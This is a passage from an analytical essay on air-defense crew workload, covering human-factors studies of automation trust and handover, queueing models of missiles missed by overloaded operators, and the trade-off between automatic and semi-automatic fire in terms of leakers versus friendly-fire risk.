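That is 77 seconds for a wave of eight and 112 for a wave of 25. Weapon assignment broke down at smaller wave sizes. Assignment times were already rising steeply at eight aircraft, and Jorgensen and Strub concluded that the operator was overloaded by then. The delay peaked at 176 seconds per aircraft in waves of 16, then fell to about 100 in larger waves. But crews also completed assignments for a smaller share of the aircraft they had identified, 49 percent in waves of 25 or more compared with about 70 percent in small and medium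 waves, so the shorter delay did not mean they had recovered. The researchers suspected that operators had switched to faster but worse choices.

The 208 seconds include time that an aircraft spent waiting while the operators dealt with others, so they do not mean that a crew could engage only one aircraft every three and a half minutes. The completion rates may also be too high or too low. They leave out aircraft that the crew never identified, which raises the rates, but instructions that the experimenters gave during the sessions to clear false tracks from the screens may have lowered them.

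Software now does much of what these people did, and in Patriot's semi-automatic mode an operator only has to order the shot. The old measurements therefore understate what a crew can do today, as long as it accepts the computer's work. A crew that distrusts the computer's labels and checks each one by hand has to do part of the 1975 job itself. Identification alone took the 1975 crews more than 60 seconds, which would use up most of a 73-second window.

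Recent experiments have mostly tested narrower skills. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people watch seven-second clips of a drone swarm and report the color of one drone that vanishes. In *Workload-dependent hemispheric asymmetries during the emotion-cognition interaction*, people sort birds, registered drones and unregistered drones near a simulated airport, then warn off or repel the dangerous ones while listening to emotional speech. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, people judge the threat from aircraft on a simulated radar, with at most 10 on the screen at once. None of these experiments has a trained crew order shots at a growing number of attackers until it falls behind.

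Grigoraș and Mușat, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* (2025), argue that operators who must analyze each track and activate each weapon by hand give a swarm time to break through. The arithmetic supports this for a large enough swarm, but they do not measure how large it would have to be.

### Whether practice and extra crews remove the limit

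A fixed number for crew capacity may be misleading, because people learn. The best evidence comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that simulated part of the American air-defense network between 1952 and 1954. It ran four experiments, each with about 40 men over six weeks. The first crew were college students, who soon had so little to do that they did homework during the sessions. Later crews came from the Air Force, and the researchers raised the load from session to session by adding hostile aircraft and changing the friendly traffic.

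Chapman (1957), in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, reports that the crews increased the load they could handle "several fold" by learning which information they could ignore and taking shortcuts in processing the rest. Chapman credits practicing under realistic conditions and learning their results promptly. Chapman, Kennedy and colleagues (1959), in *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, concluded that designers and managers should rely on this ability to adapt.

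This conflicts with Boslaugh's account, in which crews' performance collapsed above 20 raids regardless of experience. RAND's finding is better documented. But the naval crews also had less room to improve, because somebody had to mark every contact by hand. Practice can teach a crew to skip harmless tracks, but it does much less to speed up the marking.

The same distinction limits how far RAND's result applies to a mass attack. A crew that ignores 80 harmless tracks out of 100 has only 20 left to work on, so its capacity appears to be five times larger. If 100 missiles arrive with no friendly aircraft among them, the crew has nothing to ignore. Its shortcuts would still help, but probably not fivefold. Ignoring tracks is also risky. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that sailors in the Red Sea discard false radar echoes so routinely that they could discard a missile.

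With each night of the Army's 1975 experiment, crews became about 13 seconds faster at identification but about 20 seconds slower at weapon assignment. Jorgensen and Strub thought fatigue might have hidden the benefit of practice in weapon assignment, the harder task. A more experienced crew, tested in a single session, assigned weapons in 63 seconds, compared with 82 for the ordinary crews on comparable aircraft, which is a real improvement but far less than a several-fold one.

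Adding people helps only if they can work in parallel. An extra person in the chain of command can slow decisions down. In the 1975 experiment, assigning a weapon took 131 seconds when the officer stood behind the operators and told them what to do, compared with 92 seconds when the officer sat at the console and did it directly. Extra crews are more useful if each can take its own share of the attackers, as American ships did in the Second World War by dividing the sky into wedges. Four crews that can each handle four missiles could stop 16 coming evenly from all sides. If all 16 come through one wedge, its crew faces four times as many as it can handle unless the other crews can quickly take over some of them.

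A heavier attack can make an air defense less effective even when the crew is not the bottleneck. *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System* (Sinaiko and Shpiner, 1960) tested a simulated defense in which a computer ranked the threats and controlled the fighters with no human intervention. With three fighters, it shot down 68 percent of the targets in a light attack and 57 percent in a heavy one. With six fighters, it shot down 91 and 85 percent. When 60 targets came in half an hour, about a third reached the defended area even with six fighters.

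## Whether a crew can take over in the middle of an attack

Estimates of crew capacity usually assume practiced people who already know what is in the sky. A crew that has spent hours watching a computer run the defense may have lost track of the situation or fallen out of practice, and it needs time to go from watching to acting. Turning automation on in an emergency is risky too, because a crew that has worked by hand for weeks has not practiced supervising the system.

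### What a crew loses while the computer works

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about people who supervise automated plants and cockpits, is the classic account of these losses. Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave those same people to handle whatever the automation cannot.

People who control a process by hand remember their earlier predictions and decisions rather than a list of readings, and this knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A ship's crew may have 73 seconds to deal with a low-flying missile. Unlike those operators, a crew that takes over in the middle of an attack has already been watching the screens, but people who have only watched have made few of the decisions that build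 this knowledge. Researchers call the result a loss of situation awareness, meaning that people no longer know what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

Skill also fades without practice. An experienced plant operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner, overshooting a new setting and correcting instead of reaching it in a few smooth actions. The operator also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. Modern air-defense crews do little steering by hand, so they have less of this skill to lose. They depend more on knowledge, such as which friendly flight paths the software tends to mistake for missiles. Bainbridge argues that people recall such knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and that they learn it properly only by acting on it and seeing the result. Few crews get that chance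 in combat. American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the 2003 war, so most of the 40 or so American batteries probably never fired.

Boredom adds to both problems. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit doesn't favor either firing mode, because a crew waiting for a rare attack in semi-automatic mode watches the same quiet screen as a crew in automatic mode. Manual control keeps people alert only if there is enough traffic to work on.

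People also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. That delay comes straight off the time budget:

engagements a crew can order = (time budget − time to take over) / time per decision

A late takeover hurts most against fast threats. To illustrate with invented delays, suppose a crew needs 20 seconds to take over and another 20 for each decision. Against missiles that leave 73 seconds, the takeover delay reduces the number of engagements the crew can order from three to two. If poor awareness also slows each decision to 30 seconds, the crew can order only one. Against drones that leave 450 seconds, the takeover delay alone reduces the number from 22 to 21.

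Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants follows the same logic. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can take over by hand. If they have less, they may be able to gain time with responses they have practiced on a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. An air-defense commander has no equivalent to not building the plant, because the enemy decides whether to attack.

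### How much worse people do after a handover

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), defends a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Most of these researchers had worked on the meta-analysis. DOA stands for degree of automation. The lumberjack effect is that the more of a task people automate, the better it goes while the automation works and the worse it goes when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

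For each experiment, the researchers ranked the test conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed. They then compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means always with worse. The average tau was 0.51 in routine work. In nine of the experiments, people also had to resume the task by hand after a complete breakdown, and the average tau was then −0.34. If we ignore ties, more automation went with better performance in about three out of four routine comparisons, and with worse performance in about two out of three after a breakdown. Tau measures how consistently performance fell, not how far, so a commander cannot use these figures to estimate how many engagements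 a crew would lose.

The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analyzing information and began choosing what to do. For experiments that compared these two arrangements, the tau after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two experiments contributed to that number. If the result holds up, it favors semi-automatic mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion. In its simulation, a computer found and identified targets, and pilots who kept the final decision to release a weapon responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots working with full automation.

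The main challenge came from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019), which tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Most of the pooled experiments had used students. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling a failure, and it improved their awareness on the study's own measure.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test what happens when automation fails. The simulated fault was a stuck valve in the plant, and the computerized procedures that helped the operators kept working. They also objected that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than whether they knew the current values. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. The first objection is the strongest. Even so, Wickens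 and colleagues conceded that the evidence from complex, realistic work was ambiguous.

The distinction between a failed plant and a failed aid applies to air defense. An incoming missile is like the stuck valve, a problem that working automation should help people solve. When the automation mislabeled aircraft in 2003, the aid itself failed. The lumberjack effect is a risk when the aid fails in this way or stops working during an attack.

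The effect is a weak argument against putting a battery in semi-automatic mode well before an attack. A crew that has been ordering its own engagements for a week doesn't have to switch suddenly to manual control, and should know the air picture better than a crew that has been watching the computer. The effect is a stronger argument against staying in automatic mode and relying on people to step in when the software goes wrong.

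### Why false alarms and misses damage trust differently

How a crew uses automation also depends on which errors it has seen the automation make. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (getting on with other work while the alarm is silent). False alarms reduce compliance because people learn that an alarm may be wrong. When an alarm misses real events, people rely on it less and keep checking for themselves, because they learn that it can stay silent when there is danger.

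Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots hold a cursor on target with a joystick while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft on course to pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, 80 in each 14-minute run. The basic alert classified 60 of the 80 aircraft correctly in both versions of the experiment. In the first version it missed ten conflicts and gave ten false alarms, and in the second it missed four and gave 16 false alarms. Pilots complied with the alert less in the second version, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. They could look away from the traffic display while the alert was silent.

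Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers have reason to accept more false alarms to avoid misses. That makes sense for alerts, since a false alarm only briefly distracts and annoys the operator, but not for automatic fire, where a false alarm can launch a missile at a friendly aircraft.

The experiment also helps explain how a crew could learn in quiet weeks to doubt alarms that would mostly be real in an attack. The second alert caught 91 percent of real conflicts and sounded falsely for 47 percent of harmless aircraft. If air-defense software had the same error rates, a quiet stretch with 100 tracks, two of them hostile, would produce about 48 alarms, of which about 46 would be false. An attack with 90 hostile tracks out of 100 would produce about 87 alarms, of which 82 would be real.

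An aid can also be too unreliable to be worth having. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier research that puts the threshold at about 75 percent reliability, below which people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it. But no single threshold fits every task, because an aid's value depends on how well people would do without it. Suppose 20 missiles are coming and an operator has time to judge only eight, all correctly. Software that is right 70 percent of the time would label 14 correctly. But an operator who had time to judge all 20 and got 18 right would do worse by following the software.

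Dzindolet and colleagues found that whether people overuse or underuse an aid can depend on when they see its answer. In their experiments, students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The task resembles the target-finding part of combat identification, but the students did not have to tell friend from enemy.

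In one experiment, the students saw a computer's verdict on each photograph before giving their own. They made more errors by following the computer when it was wrong (an error score of 0.27) than by rejecting it when it was right (0.13), whether the computer was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. Other students gave their own answer first. At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly picked trials, and they chose whether to use their own answers or the computer's. Even among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81 percent chose their own answers.

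A commander who decides in advance whether to allow automatic fire is more like the second group. An operator at a Patriot console, who sees the software's label before deciding whether to fire, is more like the first. The same unit might therefore distrust the computer when choosing a mode but trust its labels too much once an attack begins.

### Whether distrust disappears under load

Switching off automation would do much less harm if crews turned it back on when they were overwhelmed. Most of the extra attackers that got through would do so before it was back on.

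Operators who distrust the computer may well rely on it anyway during a mass attack. Checking a label takes attention, and an operator with fifty tracks has little to spare. The operator must then either accept the computer's answer or not look at the track at all. Some evidence suggests that relying on the computer would be sensible. Bainbridge cites research in which people did better by hand when controlling one simple process, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

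Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by H. W. Sinaiko, who had watched people share the work of making assignments with a computer. They were willing to let the computer do most of it when loads were light, but "much more often stepped in" and overrode it when loads were heavy. This is the opposite of what the optimistic view predicts. Bainbridge thinks the operators' opinion of the computer's abilities explains it, which would make sense if people want to handle the difficult cases themselves.

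In another study that Bainbridge mentions, people with a computer aid still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer, so the whole system performed worse than it did without the aid. An air-defense crew that keeps automation running but rechecks every label could have the same problem.

Habit may also keep a crew in manual control. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which people ran a simulated orange-juice plant and could switch each part between manual and automatic control. They rarely changed their first choice within a session, even after a part of the plant had failed. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) notes that people often choose badly when to turn automation on, and that earlier research attributes this to misjudging how hard the task is. A crew that underestimates an attack in its first minute might have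 no time left to correct the mistake.

Even a crew that wants help from automation may be too busy to switch it on. De Greef and Arciszewski argue in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that an overloaded operator would very likely neglect this extra task.

Turning the automation on mid-attack would also create work. The computer would start with whatever was waiting in its queue, including any mislabeled aircraft the crew had not yet had time to check. Someone would have to spot those within seconds, and Bainbridge doubts that people can supervise a computer at that speed. If it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, people cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The crew must also know which tasks the computer has taken over. By Hawley's account, the officer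 whose order led to the F/A-18 shootdown had lost track of this.

Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to give a computer back the authority to fire, so the results are no basis for assuming that a crew would do so in time. Sinaiko's observation is a reason to doubt it. A commander who relies on switching back to automatic fire during an attack should either have the crew practice the switch or not leave the decision to them.

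### Automation that steps in when the crew is busy

Adaptive automation takes the second approach. The computer estimates the operator's workload, takes over tasks as the workload rises and hands them back when it falls. In the naval design that de Greef and Arciszewski describe, the system stores two assessments of every track, one from the operator and one from the computer. This allows the computer to have any of four levels of authority.

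| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its view of a track when the operator asks |
| Consent | Also alerts the operator when the two views differ |
| Veto | Acts on its own view and tells the operator, who can intervene |
| System | Acts on its own view without telling the operator |

The computer can apply different levels of automation to different tasks and tracks, so it might take over identifying distant airliners while the operator continues to handle suspicious contacts.

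An operator's workload is hard to measure. Heart rate and similar signals lag behind events, and people under strain can keep performing well by trying harder. De Greef and Arciszewski instead used the number and type of tracks on the screen and signs that the operator was falling behind. They tested 18 university students on scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16, respectively, behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload higher at each step, so even a simple count of tracks seems to be a usable measure.

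Another sign, growing disagreement between the operator's assessment and the computer's, is more troubling for air defense. The system treats it as evidence that the operator cannot keep up. That may usually be right, but an operator who correctly rejects a run of bad labels would also disagree with the computer more and more, and the system could then give the computer more authority. De Greef and Arciszewski combine this signal with reaction times, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since an operator investigating a doubtful label may also be slow to respond.

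*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (de Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) reports the main test, in which eight naval officers worked with a realistic simulation of a warship's command system. Adaptive automation improved efficiency by 60 percent overall and by 65 percent in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, and the researchers found no negative side effects.

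This appears to be the same trial that de Greef and Arciszewski describe in more detail. Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy worked through 20-minute scenarios, half of them conventional air and surface warfare and half operations against smugglers with a possible terrorist attack. They performed better with adaptive automation and reported no difference in workload or trust. The researchers recorded how many tracks people handled and how fast they reacted to alerts, so a 60 percent gain does not mean that 60 percent fewer missiles would get through. Finding no side effects among eight participants is also weak evidence that there are none.

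*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) later tested how the handover should happen. In the study, 24 qualified U.S. Army aviators did several tasks at once while a computer model of their workload determined when automation should help. In some sessions the automation took over by itself, and in others the aviators decided whether to accept it. When they had the choice, they kept a much better understanding of the situation across the handover, relied on the automation more appropriately, and spent less time monitoring tasks it was already doing.

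A display explaining the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload, which the researchers had expected it to reduce. The aviators also understood more with the plainer display. They were apparently too pressed for time to read the explanations.

These results seem to conflict with the view that overloaded operators will neglect to switch automation on. The conflict is smaller if, as Vogl and colleagues recommend, the computer detects the overload and offers to switch automation on, so that the person only has to accept. Accepting still takes a few seconds. That delay hardly matters against drones that leave the crew seven minutes, but it could make the crew miss an engagement against a missile that leaves 23 seconds.

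*The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, a report by the Dutch research organization TNO, says that operators constantly adjust to the demands of their work, and that if the system is also adjusting to them, the combination may become unstable. For example, if an operator makes an extra effort as an attack builds, the system might classify the operator as not needing help and hand back tasks, which could then overwhelm the operator.

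### How far these results apply to combat crews

Most of the experiments used students, who were new to the task and had little at stake. Trained crews probably lose less awareness when control shifts between them and the automation, because they know better what to look for. The study of nuclear operators fits that expectation, but its findings are disputed, so the question remains open. The trials with naval officers and Army aviators deserve more weight than those with students, but their participants did not face a stream of missiles with real lives at risk.

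A participant who resumes a task after an hour of automation has also not lost skill the way a crew might over months. The experiments are therefore better evidence about awareness and trust than about skill, and could understate what a crew loses on a long deployment. Fear and exhaustion might reduce a crew's performance further. On the other hand, RAND's air-defense crews of the 1950s learned to handle several times their original load, and few experiments give people enough practice to do that.

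Much therefore depends on how crews train. *Staying in Control* (Young, 2024) recommends periodically reintroducing manual control to remedy mental underload. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on work in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A crew that normally works by hand would instead need to practice turning on automatic fire halfway through a simulated attack and catching the software's mistakes.

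## When manual control costs more than it saves

Practicing the switch to automatic fire is worthwhile only if a crew working by hand would miss attackers that the computer could have stopped. A commander can estimate how many using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and then compare that with the number of friendly aircraft that manual control spares.

### Missiles as impatient customers

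D. Y. Barrer, who worked on weapons evaluation at the Institute for Defense Analyses, published two papers in 1957 about customers who leave if nobody serves them in time. In *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks* (Barrer, 1957), each customer has a fixed time limit, and the clerks pick at random from the people waiting. One of Barrer's examples, quoted in Improbable Research's *How waiting in line is like war* (2012), is an attacking aircraft that stays within range of the defense's weapons for only a limited time.

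In an air defense, the operators are the clerks, and deciding on a shot and ordering it is the service. Suppose missiles arrive at an average rate of λ per minute, and each of c operators can complete μ engagements per minute. If λ is greater than cμ, the operators are always busy and complete cμ engagements a minute between them. They never get to the rest:

fraction missed = 1 − cμ/λ

Two operators who each need 15 seconds per engagement can complete eight a minute. If 20 missiles arrive every minute, the crew can't engage 60 percent of them. Some of the missiles it does engage will also get through, because interceptors sometimes miss.

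*Efficiency-Driven Heavy-Traffic Approximations for Many-Server Queues with Abandonments* (Whitt, 2004) derives the same formula for telephone call centers, where callers hang up if they wait too long. The formula works well under heavy overload but predicts too few hang-ups near capacity. A center with 100 agents and five-minute calls can handle 20 calls a minute. At 22 calls a minute, the formula predicts that 9 percent of callers will hang up, and the exact figure is 10 percent. At 20.4 calls a minute, it predicts 2 percent, but the exact figure is 5 percent.

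Small teams do worse than large ones. By exact calculation, a single agent with the same slight overload loses almost 8 percent of calls, even if callers are willing to wait 100 times as long as an average call lasts. This happens because calls arrive unevenly, and an agent cannot use idle minutes to handle calls that come later. Targets also arrive unevenly, and an air-defense crew cannot use quiet periods to handle later ones.

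### Losses below capacity

A crew can therefore miss attackers even when it is fast enough on average. The worst case is one in which a missile cannot wait at all, so it gets past whenever it arrives while every operator is busy. The Erlang loss formula, which telephone engineers use to predict how many callers will get a busy signal, covers this case. For two operators it is:

fraction missed = (a²/2) / (1 + a + a²/2)

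Here a is the offered load, λ/μ, the average number of missiles that arrive in the time one engagement takes. Two operators can keep up, on average, with a load of 2. O'Reilly's *Erlang-B Table* gives a loss of 20 percent at a load of 1 and 40 percent at a load of 2, and the formula gives 62 percent at a load of 4. A crew with a load of half its capacity would therefore miss one missile in five. According to Virtamo's *Loss system*, the loss depends only on the average engagement time, so it makes no difference whether every engagement takes 15 seconds or some take 5 and others 40, as long as the average is still 15.

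Operators can briefly delay engaging most missiles, so the last column of the table uses the standard formula for a first-come, first-served queue and allows each missile to wait up to 45 seconds for an operator. All three columns assume two operators and an average of 15 seconds per engagement, and the last two assume that missiles arrive at random.

| Missiles per minute | Offered load | Missed, by the overload formula | Missed if missiles cannot wait | Missed if they can wait 45 seconds |
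|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 20% | 1% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 40% | 12% |
| 16 | 4 | 50% | 62% | 50% |

The extra time nearly eliminates the loss when missiles arrive at half the rate the crew can handle, because it lets the crew catch up after several arrive close together. It helps much less when missiles keep arriving at twice the rate the crew can handle, because the crew never catches up.

The table also counts an engagement as complete if an operator starts it in time. Barrer's other paper, *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service* (Barrer, 1957), considers a stricter rule, under which a customer counts as lost when time runs out even if a clerk has begun helping. That rule suits missiles better, because an operator who needs 15 seconds and starts on a missile with 10 seconds left will waste the effort. An overloaded crew that always takes the oldest track first could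 do this repeatedly, so it should skip missiles it can no longer stop.

In *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory*, Ma, Wu and Liu (2022) treat a ship's weapons, rather than a person, as the clerk. In their main example, four ships each have seven fire units, and each unit takes a minute on average to intercept a missile. If one missile arrives every nine seconds from a ship's direction, that is enough work to occupy 6.7 of its seven units. Ships that shared targets let fewer missiles through than ships that each guarded one direction. When all the fire units are busy, a faster decision to shoot doesn't help, whether a person or a computer makes it.

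### A raid of 20 missiles

This example uses a single raid because it is easier to calculate than a continuous stream. The inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any real system, and "manual" means semi-automatic mode. Twenty missiles arrive together, and the defense has 60 seconds to order its shots. Two operators need 15 seconds for each engagement, and each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target.

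The operators can order 2 × 60/15 = 8 engagements. On average these destroy 6.4 missiles, so 13.6 get through. In automatic mode, if the radar and launchers can keep up, the system engages all 20 and an average of four get through, 9.6 fewer than under manual control.

| Raid | Engaged manually | Expected leakers, manual | Engaged automatically | Expected leakers, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
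| 20 missiles, ample interceptors | 8 | 13.6 | 20 | 4 |
| 20 missiles, 10 interceptors ready | 8 | 13.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 missiles, ample interceptors | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The two modes perform equally well against raids of up to eight missiles, so a test with small raids would show no extra leakers under manual control. If the test also included friendly aircraft, it would probably show fewer false engagements under manual control, which would then look like the better mode. Such tests may be realistic for most days. Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, note that attackers often fire fewer than ten threats in the period of interest.

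The attacker's timing matters as much as the number of missiles. If the same 20 missiles arrived at even intervals over two and a half minutes, the crew could engage them all. An attacker who knows people must approve each shot has good reason to make the missiles arrive together.

A crew short of time can get more from each decision by firing two interceptors at once. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of success, the pair destroys its target 96 percent of the time. With eight such decisions, the crew destroys 7.7 missiles on average instead of 6.4, which narrows the gap only slightly and uses 16 interceptors instead of eight.

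### When interceptors run out first

With only ten interceptors ready, automatic mode lets 12 missiles through, compared with 13.6 under manual control. The crew was going to use eight of the ten anyway, so the computer's speed adds only two shots. The general rule is:

expected leakers = missiles − kill probability × the smallest of (missiles, engagements the crew or computer can order, interceptors ready)

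*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar limit for defenders that intercept drones. The number of engagements in each time window equals the number of defenders or attackers, whichever is smaller.

A shortage of interceptors also changes how the defense should fire. Atkinson and Kress prove that a defense certain to run out destroys the most targets by firing one interceptor at a time and checking the result before firing another at the same target. This avoids using two interceptors on a missile that one would have destroyed. In the example, an automatic system that fired its ten interceptors in pairs would destroy only 4.8 missiles and let 15.2 through, which is worse than the slower crew would do with single shots.

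When a defense fires this way until it runs out, the expected number of targets destroyed is the number of interceptors times the kill probability. Over a long campaign, this can erase the advantage of automatic mode. Atkinson and Kress assume a stock of 100 interceptors, which they consider typical for a U.S. Navy warship. If that ship faces 13 raids of 20 missiles without resupply, it uses all 100 interceptors in the first five raids in automatic mode, while in manual mode they last until the thirteenth. Either way, the ship destroys 80 missiles and lets 180 through.

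After five raids, 20 missiles would have gotten through in automatic mode and 68 in manual. If a supply ship then arrived, or the attacker ran out of missiles, automatic mode would have prevented 48 hits. Its advantage in a long campaign depends on resupply or on the attacks ending before the interceptors run out.

Interceptors are also expensive, at $2 million to $10 million each according to Atkinson and Kress. In the raid of 20, automatic mode fires 12 more interceptors and stops 9.6 more missiles, so each additional missile stopped takes 1.25 interceptors, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million. Whether that is worth the money depends on whether the missile would have hit something valuable, such as a warship, or landed in a field.

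Decoys can make manual mode more effective than automatic mode if operators identify them quickly and accurately. Suppose ten of the 20 objects are decoys, only ten interceptors are ready, and the software cannot tell decoys from real missiles. On average, automatic mode would fire five interceptors at real missiles, destroy four and let six through. A crew that could recognize decoys at a glance and use all eight of its engagements on real missiles would let only 3.6 through. But if operators needed the full 15 seconds to check each object, they would reach only four real missiles on average and let 6.8 through.

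### Setting leakers against friendly fire

The comparison so far leaves out the risk of firing on friendly aircraft, which is the reason for manual control. Suppose ten friendly aircraft appear on the radar during a watch, or duty shift. The system has a 0.02 chance of firing at each one in automatic mode and a 0.005 chance in manual mode, so the expected number of false engagements per watch is 0.2 in automatic mode and 0.05 in manual. If one false engagement is as bad as ten leakers, the additional false engagements in automatic mode are as bad as (0.2 − 0.05) × 10 = 1.5 more leakers per watch.

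Against n missiles, where n is more than eight, automatic mode stops 0.8 × (n − 8) more of them than the crew does. This advantage reaches 1.5 at about ten missiles. If a raid is certain, manual control is therefore better unless the raid has more than about ten missiles.

Friendly aircraft fly on most days, but a raid is rarely certain. If a raid of 20 comes with probability p during the watch, automatic mode prevents 9.6p leakers on average. It is the better choice if 9.6p is greater than 1.5, which means p must be above 0.16, or a raid in about one watch in six. With only ten interceptors ready, automatic mode prevents 1.6p leakers, so a raid would have to be almost certain, with p above 0.94.

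| Change to the example | Leakers saved by automatic mode in a raid of 20 | Raid probability above which automatic mode pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 0.16 |
| Kill probability of 0.7 | 8.4 | 0.18 |
| 10 seconds per engagement | 6.4 | 0.23 |
| 30 seconds per engagement | 12.8 | 0.12 |
| 40 friendly aircraft per watch | 9.6 | 0.63 |
| One false engagement as bad as 50 leakers | 9.6 | 0.78 |
| 10 interceptors ready | 1.6 | 0.94 |
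| 40 aircraft, and one false engagement as bad as 50 leakers | 9.6 | Never |

Interceptor quality hardly affects the break-even probability, and even raising the crew's decision time from 10 to 30 seconds only halves it. The number of friendly aircraft and the weight given to each one matter much more.

The least certain input is the chance of a false engagement, and 0.02 per aircraft is probably far too high. Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties in 2003. If that were the error rate in automatic mode and a manual crew never made a mistake, false engagements in a watch with ten aircraft would add the equivalent of only 0.005 leakers. Automatic mode would be the better choice if a raid of 20 came more often than about once in 2,000 watches. With 1,000 aircraft per watch, the threshold would be about one raid in 20 watches.

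The 2003 rate is a rough guide. Many sorties never came near a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher. Commanders also restricted automatic fire partway through the war. But the gap between one in 50 and one in 20,000 is so wide that two people who agree on everything else in the calculation could still reach opposite conclusions.

### If errors rise during a raid

A crew is probably less careful in a raid than on a quiet day, because an overloaded operator may accept the computer's labels without checking them. The example leaves this out. Suppose instead that the chance of a manual crew firing at a friendly aircraft rises steadily from 0.005 with no missiles in the air to 0.02, the same as the computer's, when 20 arrive.

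If a raid is certain, this lowers the break-even size only from about ten missiles to nine. The raid probability above which automatic mode is the better choice also falls only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14. But with ten interceptors ready, that threshold falls from 0.94 to 0.48. Automatic mode stops few extra missiles when few interceptors are available, so the comparison depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft the crew actually spares.

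The software might also get worse during a raid, for example because of debris or interference between radars. If its chance of firing at a friendly aircraft doubled to 0.04 while the crew's stayed at 0.005, automatic mode would be the better choice only if the probability of a raid were above 0.20. With only ten interceptors, it would never be the better choice. A test that measures false engagements only on quiet days can therefore overstate or understate the case for automatic mode.

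### How much damage the extra leakers do

Counting leakers treats the fourteenth hit as being as harmful as the first. This may be reasonable for missiles falling across a city, but not for missiles aimed at one ship. A model by Wayne Hughes, a retired U.S. Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, takes this into account. In its basic form, Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, calculates the damage from one salvo (a group of missiles fired together) as:

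ships put out of action = (accurate missiles fired − missiles the defenders destroy) / hits needed to put one ship out of action

Manual control reduces the number of missiles that the defenders destroy. Hughes represents defensive fire lost to unreadiness or inattention with a multiplier called "defender alertness", which runs from 0 to 1. In the raid of 20, the automatic system destroys 16 missiles and the crew destroys 6.4, so manual control would be equivalent to an alertness of 0.4. But the multiplier would have to change with the size of the raid. It would be 1 for five missiles, which the crew can handle as well as the computer, and 0.2 for 40 missiles if the computer could engage them all.

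Hughes assumes that a defense stops every accurate missile until it reaches its limit, after which every further one hits. In *An Analysis of Small Navy Tactics Using a Modified Hughes' Salvo Model*, a thesis Hughes supervised, Tiah (2007) lets some missiles through before that limit. The original assumption leaves out the one missile expected to get through in the raid of five, but it shows how quickly a fleet can collapse once an attack exceeds the defense's limit.

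Suppose four ships can each destroy four missiles per salvo, and two hits put a ship out of action. In a salvo of 18, two missiles get through and put one ship out of action. The three remaining ships can destroy only 12 of the next 18 missiles, and the other six put all three out of action. If each ship could destroy five missiles, the fleet would stop both salvos without a hit. Slightly slower crews could therefore lead to far more damage than the extra hits in the first salvo, because those hits leave fewer ships to fight the second.

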